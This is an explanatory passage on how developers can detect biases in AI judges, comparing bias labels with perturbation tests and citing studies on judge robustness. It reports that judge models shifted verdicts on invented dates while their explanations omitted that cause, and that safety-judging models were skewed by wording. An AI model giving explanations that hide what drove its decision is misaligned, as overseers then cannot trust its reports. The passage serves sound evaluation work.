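A developer who wants to know how a judge will go wrong could start with human bias labels. This takes almost no effort and suggests features worth checking, such as order, stray numbers and wording, but the labels are poor at predicting the errors themselves. A developer can't tell from "position bias" which slot will benefit, and the answer can depend on where the article is. "Anchoring" correctly predicts that a low earlier score will lower the new one, but not that scores of 1.0 and 3.9 can have the same effect, or that code reviews will hardly be affected. Results from the disease problem don't predict whether a judge will lean towards yes or no. A bias questionnaire for models is only slightly better as a predictor, because its scenarios differ from the judge's real prompts in all the ways that matter here.

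The alternative is a perturbation test. The developer takes the prompt in use, changes a feature that should make no difference, and measures how much the verdicts change. This gives both the direction and the size of the effect, but it takes more work. Running 400 pairs in both orders takes 800 calls to the judge, or 1,600 if the developer repeats each order to measure noise. If the true flip rate is 20%, the estimate will typically be off by about two percentage points. Adding three more features with two versions each, and testing every combination, would take 12,800 calls. Testing one feature at a time takes fewer calls but would miss results like the reversal Zarei and colleagues found when they moved the article. The developer also has to repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

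Changing the prompt can't reveal an error that stays the same in every version. An AI judge that gets a historical fact wrong will reward the same wrong answer whichever order the answers appear in, and only a comparison with correct answers or expert marks will expose the error. The test also can't find the effect of a feature that nobody thought to change. Some changes affect the verdict for good reasons, as the full-mark examples did, so a changed verdict doesn't show which version was wrong.

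An AI judge's explanations often leave out what moved its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented details about the author or date to pairs of answers, then swapped the details. On factual questions, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points. None of its explanations mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its explanations and still shifted by 32 points.

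Using several judges helps only to some extent, because combining their votes doesn't cancel the errors they share. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models that judged whether content was safe, and found that superficial wording could skew their preferences by up to 98%. Larger models were not consistently more robust. Combining verdicts from several models reduced the problem and brought the results closer to human judgements, but even the best combination remained sensitive to wording.
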